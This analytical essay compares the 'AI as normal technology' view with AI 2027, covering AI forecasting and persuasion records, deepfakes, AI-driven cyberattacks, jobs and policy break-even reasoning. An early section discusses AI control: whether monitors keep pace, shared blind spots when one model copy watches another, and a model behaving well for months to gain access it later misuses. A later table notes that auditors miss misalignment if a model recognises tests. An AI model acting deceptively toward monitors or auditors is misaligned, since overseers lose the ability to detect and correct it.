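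Narayanan and Kapoor think alignment is useful for reducing harmful outputs and slowing down casual criminals but, as with phishing, they do not want it to be the main defence. A model would need to know a lot about its users to judge their intentions. Giving it that information would violate the security principle of *least privilege*, which limits a program's access to what it needs, and would create new opportunities to steal personal data. This is a strong argument about misuse, where the danger comes from the user, but it applies less well to a model that causes harm when its user's intentions are innocent.

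Scott Alexander, replying for the AI Futures Project, agrees that control is important while AI is close to human ability. In *AI 2027*, a mediocre control system helps humanity survive long enough to find something better. He also accepts that control methods might work indefinitely if AI never becomes much more capable or agentic than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

Alexander doubts that it will stay that limited. He borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides all security threats into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, and not-Mossad. A good password and caution with strange emails will protect you from ordinary criminals, but nothing you do will stop Mossad. Alexander thinks ordinary computer security works because defenders can trust some of their tools, such as spam filters, and because attackers have limited resources and cannot overturn the legal system.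 A hostile superintelligence would violate all of these assumptions. He would therefore rather make sure that a superintelligence doesn't want to harm us, just as spy agencies care about the loyalty of their staff as well as the quality of their locks.

The comparison with spies supports both sides. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two lie-detector tests during the nine years he sold secrets to Moscow. Good computer security could not have stopped him, because he had legitimate access to what he sold. But the agency's tests of loyalty failed too, and limits on what each officer could see were one of the few protections left. Alignment that nobody can verify is a poor substitute for control. Mickens was also exaggerating for effect. Countries with powerful enemies do survive, usually because they have capable intelligence services of their own.

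Narayanan and Kapoor would be right if the people and programs watching AI kept up with it. Developers can check this by planting known violations and measuring what share their monitors catch. If that share held steady from one generation of models to the next, it would support the view that AI can be controlled without being aligned, and if it fell, it would support Alexander's view. It also matters whether monitors fail independently, because when a company uses one copy of a model to watch another, both may have the same blind spots.

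Evidence about the models' aims could also change the answer. If models cut corners only to finish the task in front of them, their violations should be scattered and often clumsy, and defenders can learn from each one. That would no longer be true if researchers found a model behaving well for months to gain access that it later misused.

It also matters how much damage one successful attempt can do. A monitor that stops 99 percent of 1,000 attempts lets ten through. A bank can refund ten customers, but ten successes would be far too many if each could do as much damage as one of Brodie's atomic bombs.

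## How have continuity forecasts about AI itself turned out?

Nobody knows yet whether monitors will keep up with the AI they watch, but many forecasts about AI are now old enough to score. We need to score forecasts of AI's abilities separately from forecasts of its effects on society, because the normal technology thesis is compatible with abilities improving quickly while effects arrive slowly.

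Narayanan and Kapoor mostly avoid forecasts, but their April 2025 essay contains two about AI's abilities. They thought there were few real tasks at which AI could outperform people by as much as it does in chess. They predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams with simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

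### Can AI out-forecast trained people?

A chess program beats people largely because it can examine far more positions. Narayanan and Kapoor think speed helps less in forecasting because, once a skilled team has gathered the polls and weighed the history, most of the remaining error is due to chance. A faster computer can't remove this "irreducible error".

Scott Alexander, replying for the AI Futures Project, said that natural selection had never rewarded skill in forecasting contests, so there was no reason to think people had reached the limit of forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they had not meant a biological limit. In their view, people owe their abilities to their tools, including AI. This makes the prediction harder to test, because a team that can consult an AI forecaster can copy its answers and never do much worse than the AI. A fair test needs people who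 cannot see the AI's forecasts.

Metaculus has run such a test since 2024. It gives the same questions to a team of professional forecasters and a team of leading bots, and hides the professionals' answers from the bots. A typical bot searches the news, gets probabilities from language models and combines the results. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability for it. If the professionals gave that outcome 60 percent and the bots gave it 49 percent, the bots score about −20.

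| Tournament | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

When Narayanan and Kapoor made their prediction, the professionals were well ahead and the bots showed no clear sign of catching up. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a year later the professionals led by only 0.26 points per question, which is the difference in score between forecasting 60 percent and 59.84 percent. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 94 percent of the time.

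That is a statistical tie, but it doesn't show that the teams are equally good. The reported figures imply a margin of error of about plus or minus six points, so either team could be several points better. Metaculus gave the same warning about its spring results, when the professionals did better on 64 percent of the questions but many of the bots' wins were bigger.

In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and bots, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). This is weaker evidence than the team comparison, because many entrants are amateurs who answer only a few questions, while a bot can keep answering them. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots came 37th of 551 in the summer 2025 Cup. It was also 37th among the 51 entrants who had answered more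 than three-quarters of the questions, so everyone who beat it had answered that many too.

Some experienced forecasters have changed their minds. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) recalls writing a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. By August 2026 he thought they were close. He works with a company that makes forecasting bots, but his earlier scepticism makes him more credible than most people in that position.

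Another test, ForecastBench, compares AI with *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In the autumn of 2025, the superforecasters were still ahead. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger mention in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match top forecasters, while Tyler Cowen expected one or two. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cowen, who had leaned towards the growthers in March 2020, was right again.

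The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to extrapolate to compare them with today's AI. Many of the questions also come from prediction markets whose prices forecasters can see. *The copier line* found that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. Forecasters who stay near the same price will get similar scores, whatever their skill.

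### Why has the prediction survived?

Narayanan and Kapoor said that AI would not meaningfully *outperform* trained people, and a tie doesn't contradict that. If they are right about irreducible error, the bots should catch up with the professionals and then stop improving, while if Alexander is right, the bots should pass the professionals and keep improving. A rise from −20 to about zero is compatible with both views, so it is little help in choosing between them.

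The next few seasons will be more informative. The bots gained only one point between spring and summer 2026, which could easily be luck. The margin of error is six points, so the bots could be three or four points better without it being detectable in one season. Four seasons of the same size would cut the margin to about three points.

The questions also need to match the prediction, and geopolitics and elections were only two of the 17 categories in the spring tournament. A typical question was how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. The bots were ahead on numerical questions and behind on yes-or-no questions, though the samples were small. Only the best bots are level with the professionals. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

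So the prediction about forecasting still holds, but by a much smaller margin. A prediction in April 2025 that AI would not *match* a professional team within 18 months would probably have been wrong.

### Can AI persuade people to act against their own interests?

The largest experiments on AI persuasion test an easier task, which is changing people's opinions in a conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The models changed people's opinions, but the training and instructions that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The same year, Lin and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, several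 times the usual effect of a television advertisement.

These results are impressive, but the experiments tested whether people would change their minds about a tax or a candidate, not whether they would act against their own interest. Neither experiment compared the models with trained human persuaders.

Schoenegger and colleagues came closer in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025). People took a quiz and earned more for correct answers, while a persuader argued for either the right answer or a wrong one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, got people to choose its answer about 68 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for human persuaders who were paid for success. When it argued for wrong answers, people scored lower and earned less, so they were acting against their own interest, but they didn't know it and lost very little.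 The human persuaders were ordinary people recruited online, not negotiators or con artists.

In 2024, Heiding and colleagues compared AI with human experts at phishing by sending emails to 101 volunteers. Tailored emails written entirely by AI got 54 percent of recipients to click on a link, the same share as those written by human experts, while generic emails got 12 percent. This small study fits the prediction, because AI matched the experts without beating them. The result is not very comforting, though, since a criminal can produce the AI emails at far lower cost.

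The persuasion prediction therefore remains largely untested as worded. A proper test would be hard to run, because researchers cannot ethically try to talk people into giving away their savings. But the looser idea that AI is no more persuasive than an ordinary person now looks wrong.

### Did forecasters see AI's abilities coming?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered superforecasters and specialists for a tournament on the risks of catastrophe and extinction. According to Hadshar, 169 forecasters spent four months answering questions in four stages, with rewards for accurate predictions and persuasive reasons. The institute also asked about nearer-term events so it could check some of the answers within a few years.

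One question was when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The superforecasters' median answer was 2035 and the specialists' was 2030, but systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had put the chance of an AI winning gold by 2025 at 2.3 percent, and the specialists at 8.6 percent. *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025) describes the forecasters as "all wrong" in its headline.

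The superforecasters underestimated AI on more than the Olympiad. You On AI Field Guide's *The 9.7 Percent* reports that across four AI benchmarks, they had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to the results AI achieved, while the specialists had given 24.6 percent. The same advances in language models helped with all four results, so the results were not independent, and multiplying their probabilities to get odds of about 1 in 10,000 would be wrong. It is fairer to say that the superforecasters had one large surprise than four.

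Forecasters underestimated AI's progress again this year. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), top forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. Alexander gives this as an example of how top forecasters, both human and AI, underestimate AI's progress every year, although some experts he mentions doubt that forecasting AI poses any special problem.

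The prompt that Metaculus gives its own bots may help to explain this. It includes a reminder that good forecasters favour the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". This base-rate reasoning works well on most questions about politics or business, but badly on a benchmark where scores have been rising fast for years, since the status quo there is rapid growth.

People who took rapid AI progress seriously made the same mistake. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published an influential forecast based on how much computing power it would take to train AI that could transform the economy. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that the forecast underestimated yearly growth in effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more hardware. Revised calculations moved the median date for such AI from 2053 to 2043, and even that now seems late to its author.

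But experts have not always underestimated AI progress. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a school essay. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the answers about six years later and judged them "just right" overall.

These mistakes count against the argument that AI will improve slowly because most things do, but they don't refute the more careful argument of Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI's abilities to keep improving.

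### Which social changes failed to arrive?

In January 2024, with dozens of countries about to vote, the World Economic Forum published a survey in which experts ranked false information as the most serious global risk of the next two years. Many worried about *deepfakes*, realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI.

Some cases were alarming. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake recording appeared in which the leader of a liberal party seemed to discuss rigging the vote. His party lost, but nobody has shown that the recording caused the loss. The following January, thousands of New Hampshire voters got a phone call in which a copy of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the Democratic primary. Biden won easily, and the consultant behind the call was fined $6 million.

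The flood of AI disinformation that people feared in the 2024 elections did not come. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London found only 27 viral AI fakes or pieces of AI disinformation in that year's British, French and European Parliament elections, and no evidence that they had changed a result. Meta said AI content made up less than 1 percent of the election and political misinformation that its fact-checkers identified that year.

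Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 political deepfakes from around the world and found that half were not meant to deceive. In Venezuela, for example, journalists used AI presenters to avoid arrest. Most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI, by hiring an impersonator or putting a false caption on an old photograph. Fakes had never been scarce, so making them cheaper changed little. The fakes mostly reached people who already agreed with their message.

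Manipulation that nobody notices is hard to measure, and successful manipulation would be the hardest to find. These studies also looked mainly at fake media, not at chatbots that argue with voters. Lin and colleagues found that such chatbots can change votes, but they paid participants to talk to them. A campaign would first have to get millions of its opponents' supporters to talk to its chatbot. The ability to change votes came before the effect on elections, much as the normal technology thesis would predict.

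Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* shows the same contrast within one forecast. Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published it in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He foresaw that models would reason step by step, that developers would get better answers by letting them compute for longer, and that a single training run would cost $100 million. If anything, he was too cautious about Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate and betray one another. He expected AI to match experts at it in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was already among the top 10 percent of players on an online site in 2022.

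Kokotajlo's forecasts about society were much less accurate than his forecasts about the technology. He expected AI propaganda and censorship to become so effective that the internet would split into ideological territories, each with its own platforms. Some people on the left and right have moved to separate social networks, but Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter contributed much more to that than AI propaganda did. Narayanan and Kapoor say that his predictions about the technology were "eerily accurate" and that his social predictions were mostly not even in the right direction. They are his opponents, but he conceded the point to one of them on a podcast.

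This division has at least one exception. Kokotajlo also made a correct political forecast, that the United States would restrict exports of AI chips to China, which it did in October 2022. The restrictions depended on a small number of officials, whereas the split in the internet required hundreds of millions of people to change their habits.

Forecasts about jobs have failed in a similar way. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises an article which found that AI has changed radiologists' work without replacing them. *The Wire* also describes Meta's abandoned plan to cut some teams by 60 percent and rely more on AI agents.

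All this is good evidence that AI's social effects are hard to predict, but weaker evidence that they will be small. Hardly anyone foresaw how many people would form attachments to chatbots. If forecasters have a poor record on social effects, we should also be wary of forecasts that nothing much will happen.

### What can these scores show about extinction?

The two groups in the 2022 tournament disagreed far more about extinction than about benchmarks. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 percent, while the AI specialists' was 3 percent, about eight times as high. The groups had months to discuss their reasons and were offered money for persuasive arguments, but the gap stayed wide.

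The institute tried again in a smaller project. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes how 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks reading, discussing and looking for the source of their disagreement. Over that time, the worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 percent to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1 percent to 0.12 percent.

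The sceptics were not confident that AI would turn out well. When the institute asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a median of 30 percent and the worried group 40 percent. Much of the disagreement was about the pace of change. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly and that they would need strong evidence to expect otherwise.

One could use the benchmark results to decide how much to trust each group's forecast of extinction risk. If we start by trusting the superforecasters and the specialists equally, the average forecast is 1.7 percent. The specialists gave about 2.5 times as much probability to what happened on the benchmarks. If we count that as a single piece of evidence and raise our trust in the specialists relative to the superforecasters by the same factor, the weighted average rises to 2.3 percent. If we count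 it as four independent pieces, the average rises to 2.9 percent.

Even this modest shift is justified only if people who are better at predicting benchmarks are also better at predicting extinction. The institute's own review offers little evidence that they are. Across all the questions it could score, including some on other subjects such as climate technology, the superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and forecasters' accuracy had no clear relationship with how worried they were about extinction.

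Waiting until 2100 won't settle the question either. If humanity doesn't survive, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. If it does, the result will favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only 1.03 to 1, because they gave survival a probability of 99.62 percent and the specialists gave it 97 percent.

A good record on many ordinary questions can also hide errors on the important ones. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions from four forecasting platforms. Overall, events happened about as often as forecast, but the forecasts were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

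Governments also need to know whether a particular law would reduce the risk. Alexander reports that AI forecasters did significantly worse on such conditional questions about a year ago, and experts he spoke to think AI is still behind the top superforecasters on them. The Forecasting Research Institute is studying questions of cause and effect with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

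## How can you test a continuity argument and act when the answer is unclear?

A government cannot reload the world and try a different law, as researchers can in *Freeciv*. It has to judge in advance whether a remedy that worked on an earlier technology will also work on AI. Five questions help:

1. What exactly is the claim, and which past case supports it? "AI is just another technology" is too vague to test. "Companies can stop AI-assisted break-ins with the security practices they already know" is specific enough.
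2. What mechanism do the past case and AI share?
3. What limited the harm last time, and what did that safeguard depend on?
4. Does AI's autonomy, speed or goal-directedness take away anything the safeguard depended on?
5. What could somebody observe in the next year or two that would change the verdict?

The third question usually takes the most work to answer. Admiral Nimitz overlooked it in 1945, when he trusted defences that had worked only because cities could survive the attacks that got through.

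A discontinuity claim has to pass the same test. Someone who says that AI has made computer security hopeless must name a safeguard, show which property of AI defeats it, and say what evidence would prove them wrong. It isn't enough to say that nothing like AI has existed before, because ordinary technologies such as the microwave oven were also unprecedented when they were invented.

### Are AI-assisted cyberattacks a new problem?

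On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's computer security agency, published a warning called *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used software that directs AI agents through a break-in and was originally written to test a company's own defences. The agents worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people without these tools, learned instantly from failures and cost little to run. But the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited was new, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

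In the Knight First Amendment Institute's May 2026 essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan offer a past case that looks like strong support for the claim that familiar security practices will be enough. For years, anyone has been able to download *fuzzers*, programs that find flaws in software by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs. Fuzzers find flaws on a scale that no person can match. They became mainly a tool for defence because defenders could use them too and had better access to their own systems. The same should hold for AI, since a company can use it to find flaws in its own systems and fix them before attackers find them.

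Companies protected themselves by fixing flaws before attackers found them, which worked partly because skilled attackers were scarce. The NCSC says a forgotten key that once "might have gone unnoticed" for years can now turn up in minutes.

Suppose, with invented figures, that attackers used to take about 1,000 days on average to find a given flaw, and that a company took 30 days to fix it. The attackers had about a 3 percent chance of finding it before the company fixed it. If AI makes their search a hundred times as fast, they take about 10 days on average, and their chance rises to 95 percent. To bring it back to 3 percent, the company would have to fix the flaw in about seven hours. The remedy is the same as before, but many companies could not apply it that quickly.

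Japan lost another safeguard, its language barrier, which nobody had designed. News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks* reported in October that the language had once made Japanese companies difficult targets for overseas hackers, and that AI had removed this obstacle.

According to *Double Trouble* (2026), by the staff of Nippon.com, Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October. That is about 52 a day, compared with fewer than 7 a day from April to June. Four of the October breaches each affected more than 10 million people. The regulator had received 2,094 reports since April, compared with 1,256 in the whole previous fiscal year.

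These figures are preliminary, and the regulator had never released such statistics before. People only suspect that AI helped with many of the attacks. One attack on a cloud provider can also produce reports from many of its customers. In November, an attack on a single Japanese service led to breaches at about 2,200 companies, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If each company filed a report, that attack alone would produce more reports than the regulator received from April to mid-October.

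The same article describes a private survey that avoids some of this double counting because it counts breaches at the cloud providers themselves. It found fewer than 10 a month until the summer and 52 in November. So the rise is probably real, though it may be smaller than the number of reports suggests.

The British and Japanese evidence is compatible because the NCSC described how attackers get in, while the Japanese figures count how often they succeed. Old methods can succeed much more often if somebody uses them on every company at once. The continuity argument is right here about the cause of the harm and the kind of remedy, but wrong if it means that the harm will stay at a familiar level while companies catch up.

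Companies may take a while to catch up. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports a warning from the NCSC's Dave Chismon that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. This is a reason to doubt the comparison with fuzzers, which defenders could use at least as well. But software makers are fixing flaws at record rates. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026) reports that the developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month, although a fix protects a hospital only once the hospital has installed it.

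Officials were also slow to notice the change. As late as 3 November, Martin reported that experts had not yet seen a rise in attacks to match the number of flaws being found. Three weeks later, the NCSC said there had been such a rise since September.

The verdict should change if attackers start breaking into organisations that have followed the standard advice, or if their agents become hard to detect. The agents are easy to detect now, but the NCSC warns that this may not last. On 1 December it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, with no deliberately planted flaw to find, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). This was a test, not a real attack, and the NCSC still gave familiar advice, which was to expose less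 to the internet and install fixes within hours. The case for a discontinuity would be much stronger if the NCSC had no familiar advice left to give.

### Will displaced workers find other jobs, as they did before?

About 40 percent of American workers had jobs on farms in 1900. By 2000 less than 2 percent did, yet only about 4 percent of the workforce was unemployed. People who expect AI to have a similar effect say it will destroy some jobs and create others.

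When machines took over farm tasks, food became cheaper and people spent the savings on things that other workers made. Displaced workers could move into other jobs because there were always tasks that people could do better or more cheaply than machines. If AI does 90 percent of the work in an occupation, each person can produce ten times as much, and everyone can keep their job if customers want ten times as much. At 99 percent, demand would have to grow a hundredfold. At 100 percent, no amount of extra demand would save jobs. Past automation is therefore a reasonable guide to AI that does most tasks, but a poor one to AI that does nearly all of them, including the new tasks that displaced workers would otherwise move into.

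*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), a joint statement with three *AI 2027* writers, defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and more cheaply. Both camps expect people whose tasks are automated before strong AGI exists to switch to other tasks. After that, AI would also be better than people at switching to new tasks. The *AI 2027* writers gave median dates for strong AGI between 2030 and 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years.

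Horses show how a long run of reassuring cases can end. Railways increased the demand for horses in the nineteenth century, because horses were needed to carry goods to and from the stations. Then engines became able to do nearly all the work horses could do. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960.

People have advantages over horses. They own property, they vote, and they often prefer to deal with other people. They could also keep working alongside AI that was better at everything, as long as there was too little computing power for AI to do all the work. But if AI could do an hour's worth of bookkeeping for $2, a bookkeeper could hardly charge more for the same work. Past automation does not show that wages would stay high enough to live on.

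Speed matters even if AI never reaches that point. American farm employment shrank over a century, and much of the decline came from farmers' children choosing other work. If an occupation shrank as much in ten years, workers mid-career would have to retrain.

In spring 2026, the old pattern still seemed to be holding. In their May essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan cite Derek Thompson, who worries more than they do about AI's other risks. Thompson observed that unemployment was below 5 percent and that employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation.

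These observations count against the warning by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of an imminent "bloodbath" in white-collar work. But they could hide young people's difficulty finding work, because an employer can easily leave a junior post empty, whereas dismissing experienced staff is costly. We also can't use them to predict what would happen if AI could do nearly everything, because no country has been in that situation.

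A more informative test would be to follow young people who can't get junior jobs in occupations where AI can do most of the work. If most of them find other work at similar pay, the old safeguard is still working. If they don't, and companies give newly created tasks to AI from the start, it is failing.

### When is caution worth its cost?

Governments have to act before such evidence is complete. The table gives invented costs, in billions of dollars, for two policies. Caution costs $50 billion whether or not AI turns out to be like past technologies, and halves the damage if it doesn't.

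| | AI is like past technologies | AI is unlike past technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy | 0 | 1,000 |
| Cautious policy | 50 | 550 |

If p is the probability that AI is unlike past technologies, ordinary policy costs 1,000p on average and caution costs 50 + 500p. The two are equal when p is 10 percent, the *break-even probability*, and caution is the better choice when p is higher. In general, the break-even probability is the cost of caution divided by the damage it would prevent.

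Two people can therefore agree about how likely AI is to be different and still disagree about policy. Someone who thinks caution would prevent only a tenth of the damage gets a break-even probability of 50 percent. Someone who thinks the worst outcome would cost a million billion dollars, and that caution would halve that cost, gets 0.01 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust this kind of calculation because nobody has a sound way to choose the numbers. People can still use the table to find out which number they disagree about.

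They also dispute the 50. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they warn that drastic measures could backfire. For example, strict limits on who may build or release powerful models could leave a few companies in control of the market. If the loss from caution were 300 instead of 50, the break-even probability would be 60 percent.

### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor instead propose making society more resilient. Governments would pay for AI-assisted security testing at schools, hospitals and power companies, and reward experts who report flaws. They would also screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials to make biological attacks harder. These measures would help even against attackers who don't use AI.

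They oppose *nonproliferation*, the policy of keeping dangerous AI out of most people's hands. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay from May, they argue that this policy depends on a single barrier. Models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones, and a cheaper way to train models could break the barrier. Enforcing nonproliferation would take increasingly strict measures, such as licences for each new model. They concede that testing models before release could give defenders useful time to prepare.

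They do not rule out strong measures, but they think a measure needs more justification if it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens companies that are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of making law. They cite encryption as a warning. In the 1990s, the American government feared that criminals would use encryption software, so it restricted exports and investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later undid most of the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. This is a good example of caution with serious downsides, but the comparison with AI is limited because encryption could not break into anything by itself.

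In the table's terms, resilience is attractive because it may pay for itself. If a security programme costs 20 and prevents 30 in losses from ordinary cybercrime, it is worth having whatever the value of p.

The weakness of resilience as a policy is that governments may not carry it out. It requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies and companies, while a ban needs only an order from the president. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American federal government is not known for being good at this kind of work. They want to fix the normal process of government, but someone who expects that to fail has a reason to prefer a ban, even though it is cruder.

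Scott Alexander, writing for the AI Futures Project, objects that resilience doesn't work against misaligned AI. If the attacker's AI and the defender's AI are both misaligned, they might make a deal instead of fighting. He also doubts that spreading a technology widely makes it easier for governments to respond to a crisis. For instance, it would be easier to cut off a terrorist group's money if there were a few large banks than if there were thousands of cryptocurrencies.

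His objection about misalignment is a good reason not to rely on resilience alone, but it doesn't count against protecting hospitals from the attacks they already face. Alexander also says his side doesn't want to ban open models while leaving the big companies alone. He expects the companies to reach dangerous abilities first, so he would start with them.

### Should governments act on speculative risks?

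Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a *speculative* risk because it depends on assumptions about AI that research could test. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Its path already determined whether it would hit, and more measurements soon settled the question. In their view, the risk of nuclear war is different because it depends on events that nobody can foresee, so more observation is unlikely to settle it.

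This is a good argument for research. In the table, if p is 10 percent, either policy costs 100 on average. If research could show which column applies before the government had to choose, the average cost would fall to 55, because the government would choose the cautious policy only when it was needed. Such research would therefore be worth up to 45. Narayanan and Kapoor accordingly want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major goal.

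The YR4 case is a weaker argument for waiting to act on AI. Astronomers had seven years before the asteroid could arrive, and it wouldn't come any sooner while they measured it. But AI research might not give an answer before a decision is needed.

Alexander thinks the category is incoherent. He argues that the asteroid is not special, because someone with perfect foreknowledge would also put the chance of nuclear war at either 0 or 100 percent. He adds that Narayanan and Kapoor take the erosion of social trust seriously, although nobody knows whether AI will weaken or strengthen trust. He is right that they apply the category unevenly. But it is still useful to distinguish uncertainty that research can remove from uncertainty that it can't, and a government should care which kind it faces.

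They also disagree about how early to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor compare planning for what comes after their scenario to trying to predict electricity at the start of the industrial revolution. They expect that people will be better able to prepare later. Alexander answers that we often regret not starting sooner. For example, more careful prescribing decades ago would have helped with antibiotic resistance. That example supports early preparation because doctors knew early on what they were trying to prevent. Preparing early for AI makes most sense when the danger is similarly clear and starting late would leave too little time.

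### What would both camps do now?

The joint statement grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where people from both camps looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and couldn't find any. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, then wrote a first draft of what they agreed on. They all consider alignment unsolved and want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.

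Several of the policies they support make sense whichever column of the table we are in:

| Measure | Use if AI is like past technologies | Use if AI is unlike them |
|---|---|---|
| Companies disclose their safety measures and incidents | Others can avoid the same accidents | The public finds out early about dangerous abilities |
| Independent auditors test models during and after training | They catch ordinary defects | They may catch misalignment, unless the model recognises the tests |
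| The law protects whistleblowers | Staff can expose fraud and carelessness | Staff can reveal that AI is rapidly improving itself in secret |
| Governments hire technical experts | They write better rules | They can recognise an emergency in time |
| Nobody gives current AI autonomous control of critical systems | Fewer costly accidents | A misaligned system can do less damage |

Both camps also think AI's spread through the economy is generally good, partly because people learn about its weaknesses by using it. All of these measures have drawbacks, since audits cost money and a company that discloses an incident may help its competitors or an attacker. But these drawbacks are small compared with those of stopping research, so the measures have low break-even probabilities.

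The break-even probability matters much more for expensive measures, such as licensing models or banning downloadable ones. A government that is unsure about these could pass a law now that takes effect only if auditors report a specified change, such as AI research continuing for months with no people involved. This would save the two years a legislature might otherwise need after the warning. The law would work only if auditors could measure the change and had access to a company's unreleased models. The two sides that wrote the joint statement are working on measurements that would distinguish their two predicted futures before either arrives.

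Alexander describes Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents". But in May 2026, six months after the joint statement, Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed the policies that both camps support and had seen no concrete action on them from the US federal government.
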